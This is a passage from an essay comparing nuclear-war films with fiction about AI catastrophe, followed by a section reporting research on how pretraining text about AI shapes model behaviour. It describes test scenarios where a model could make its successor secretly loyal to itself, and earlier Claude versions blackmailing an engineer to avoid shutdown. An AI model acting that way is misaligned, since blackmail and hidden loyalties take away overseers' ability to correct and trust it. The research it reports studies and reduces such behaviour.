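The comparison with nuclear winter suggests a different film from *The Day After*, which depends on a moment when the missiles land. Viewers who learn to wait for such a moment may miss a gradual loss of control over AI. However, nuclear winter begins with a sudden war, and the essay's examples of present disruption do not rule out a sudden AI catastrophe. Gradual damage is also harder to dramatise. *Threads* followed Britain's decline for years, but that decline began with a nuclear attack.

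### AI systems that learn from stories about AI

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including novels, plot summaries and articles about dangerous AI, so stories might teach them to behave like the villains. The nuclear record has no parallel for this, because a film about nuclear war could not change how a warhead behaved.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a small model from scratch. The versions differed in the text about AI used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and included science-fiction passages, film plots, news articles and research papers. The researchers then gave each version situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly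 to its own.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, in situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices, in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories and articles about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

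Extra training text about bad AI did slight harm, and only in situations like those it described. The harm disappeared after post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a helpful assistant, but the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI lasted. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on that text made bad choices 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

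The AI company Anthropic found something similar in its model, Claude. In tests with invented scenarios, earlier versions sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude "most likely" picked up its expectations of how an AI behaves from science fiction, and that its safety training had not covered this kind of situation. They trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories can help, but it does not prove that bad ones caused the problem.

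One more film about a rogue AI would add very little to the text that models are already trained on, and the experiments suggest that developers can outweigh its influence with better stories of their own. Screenwriters therefore have little reason to avoid the subject out of concern for its effect on models.
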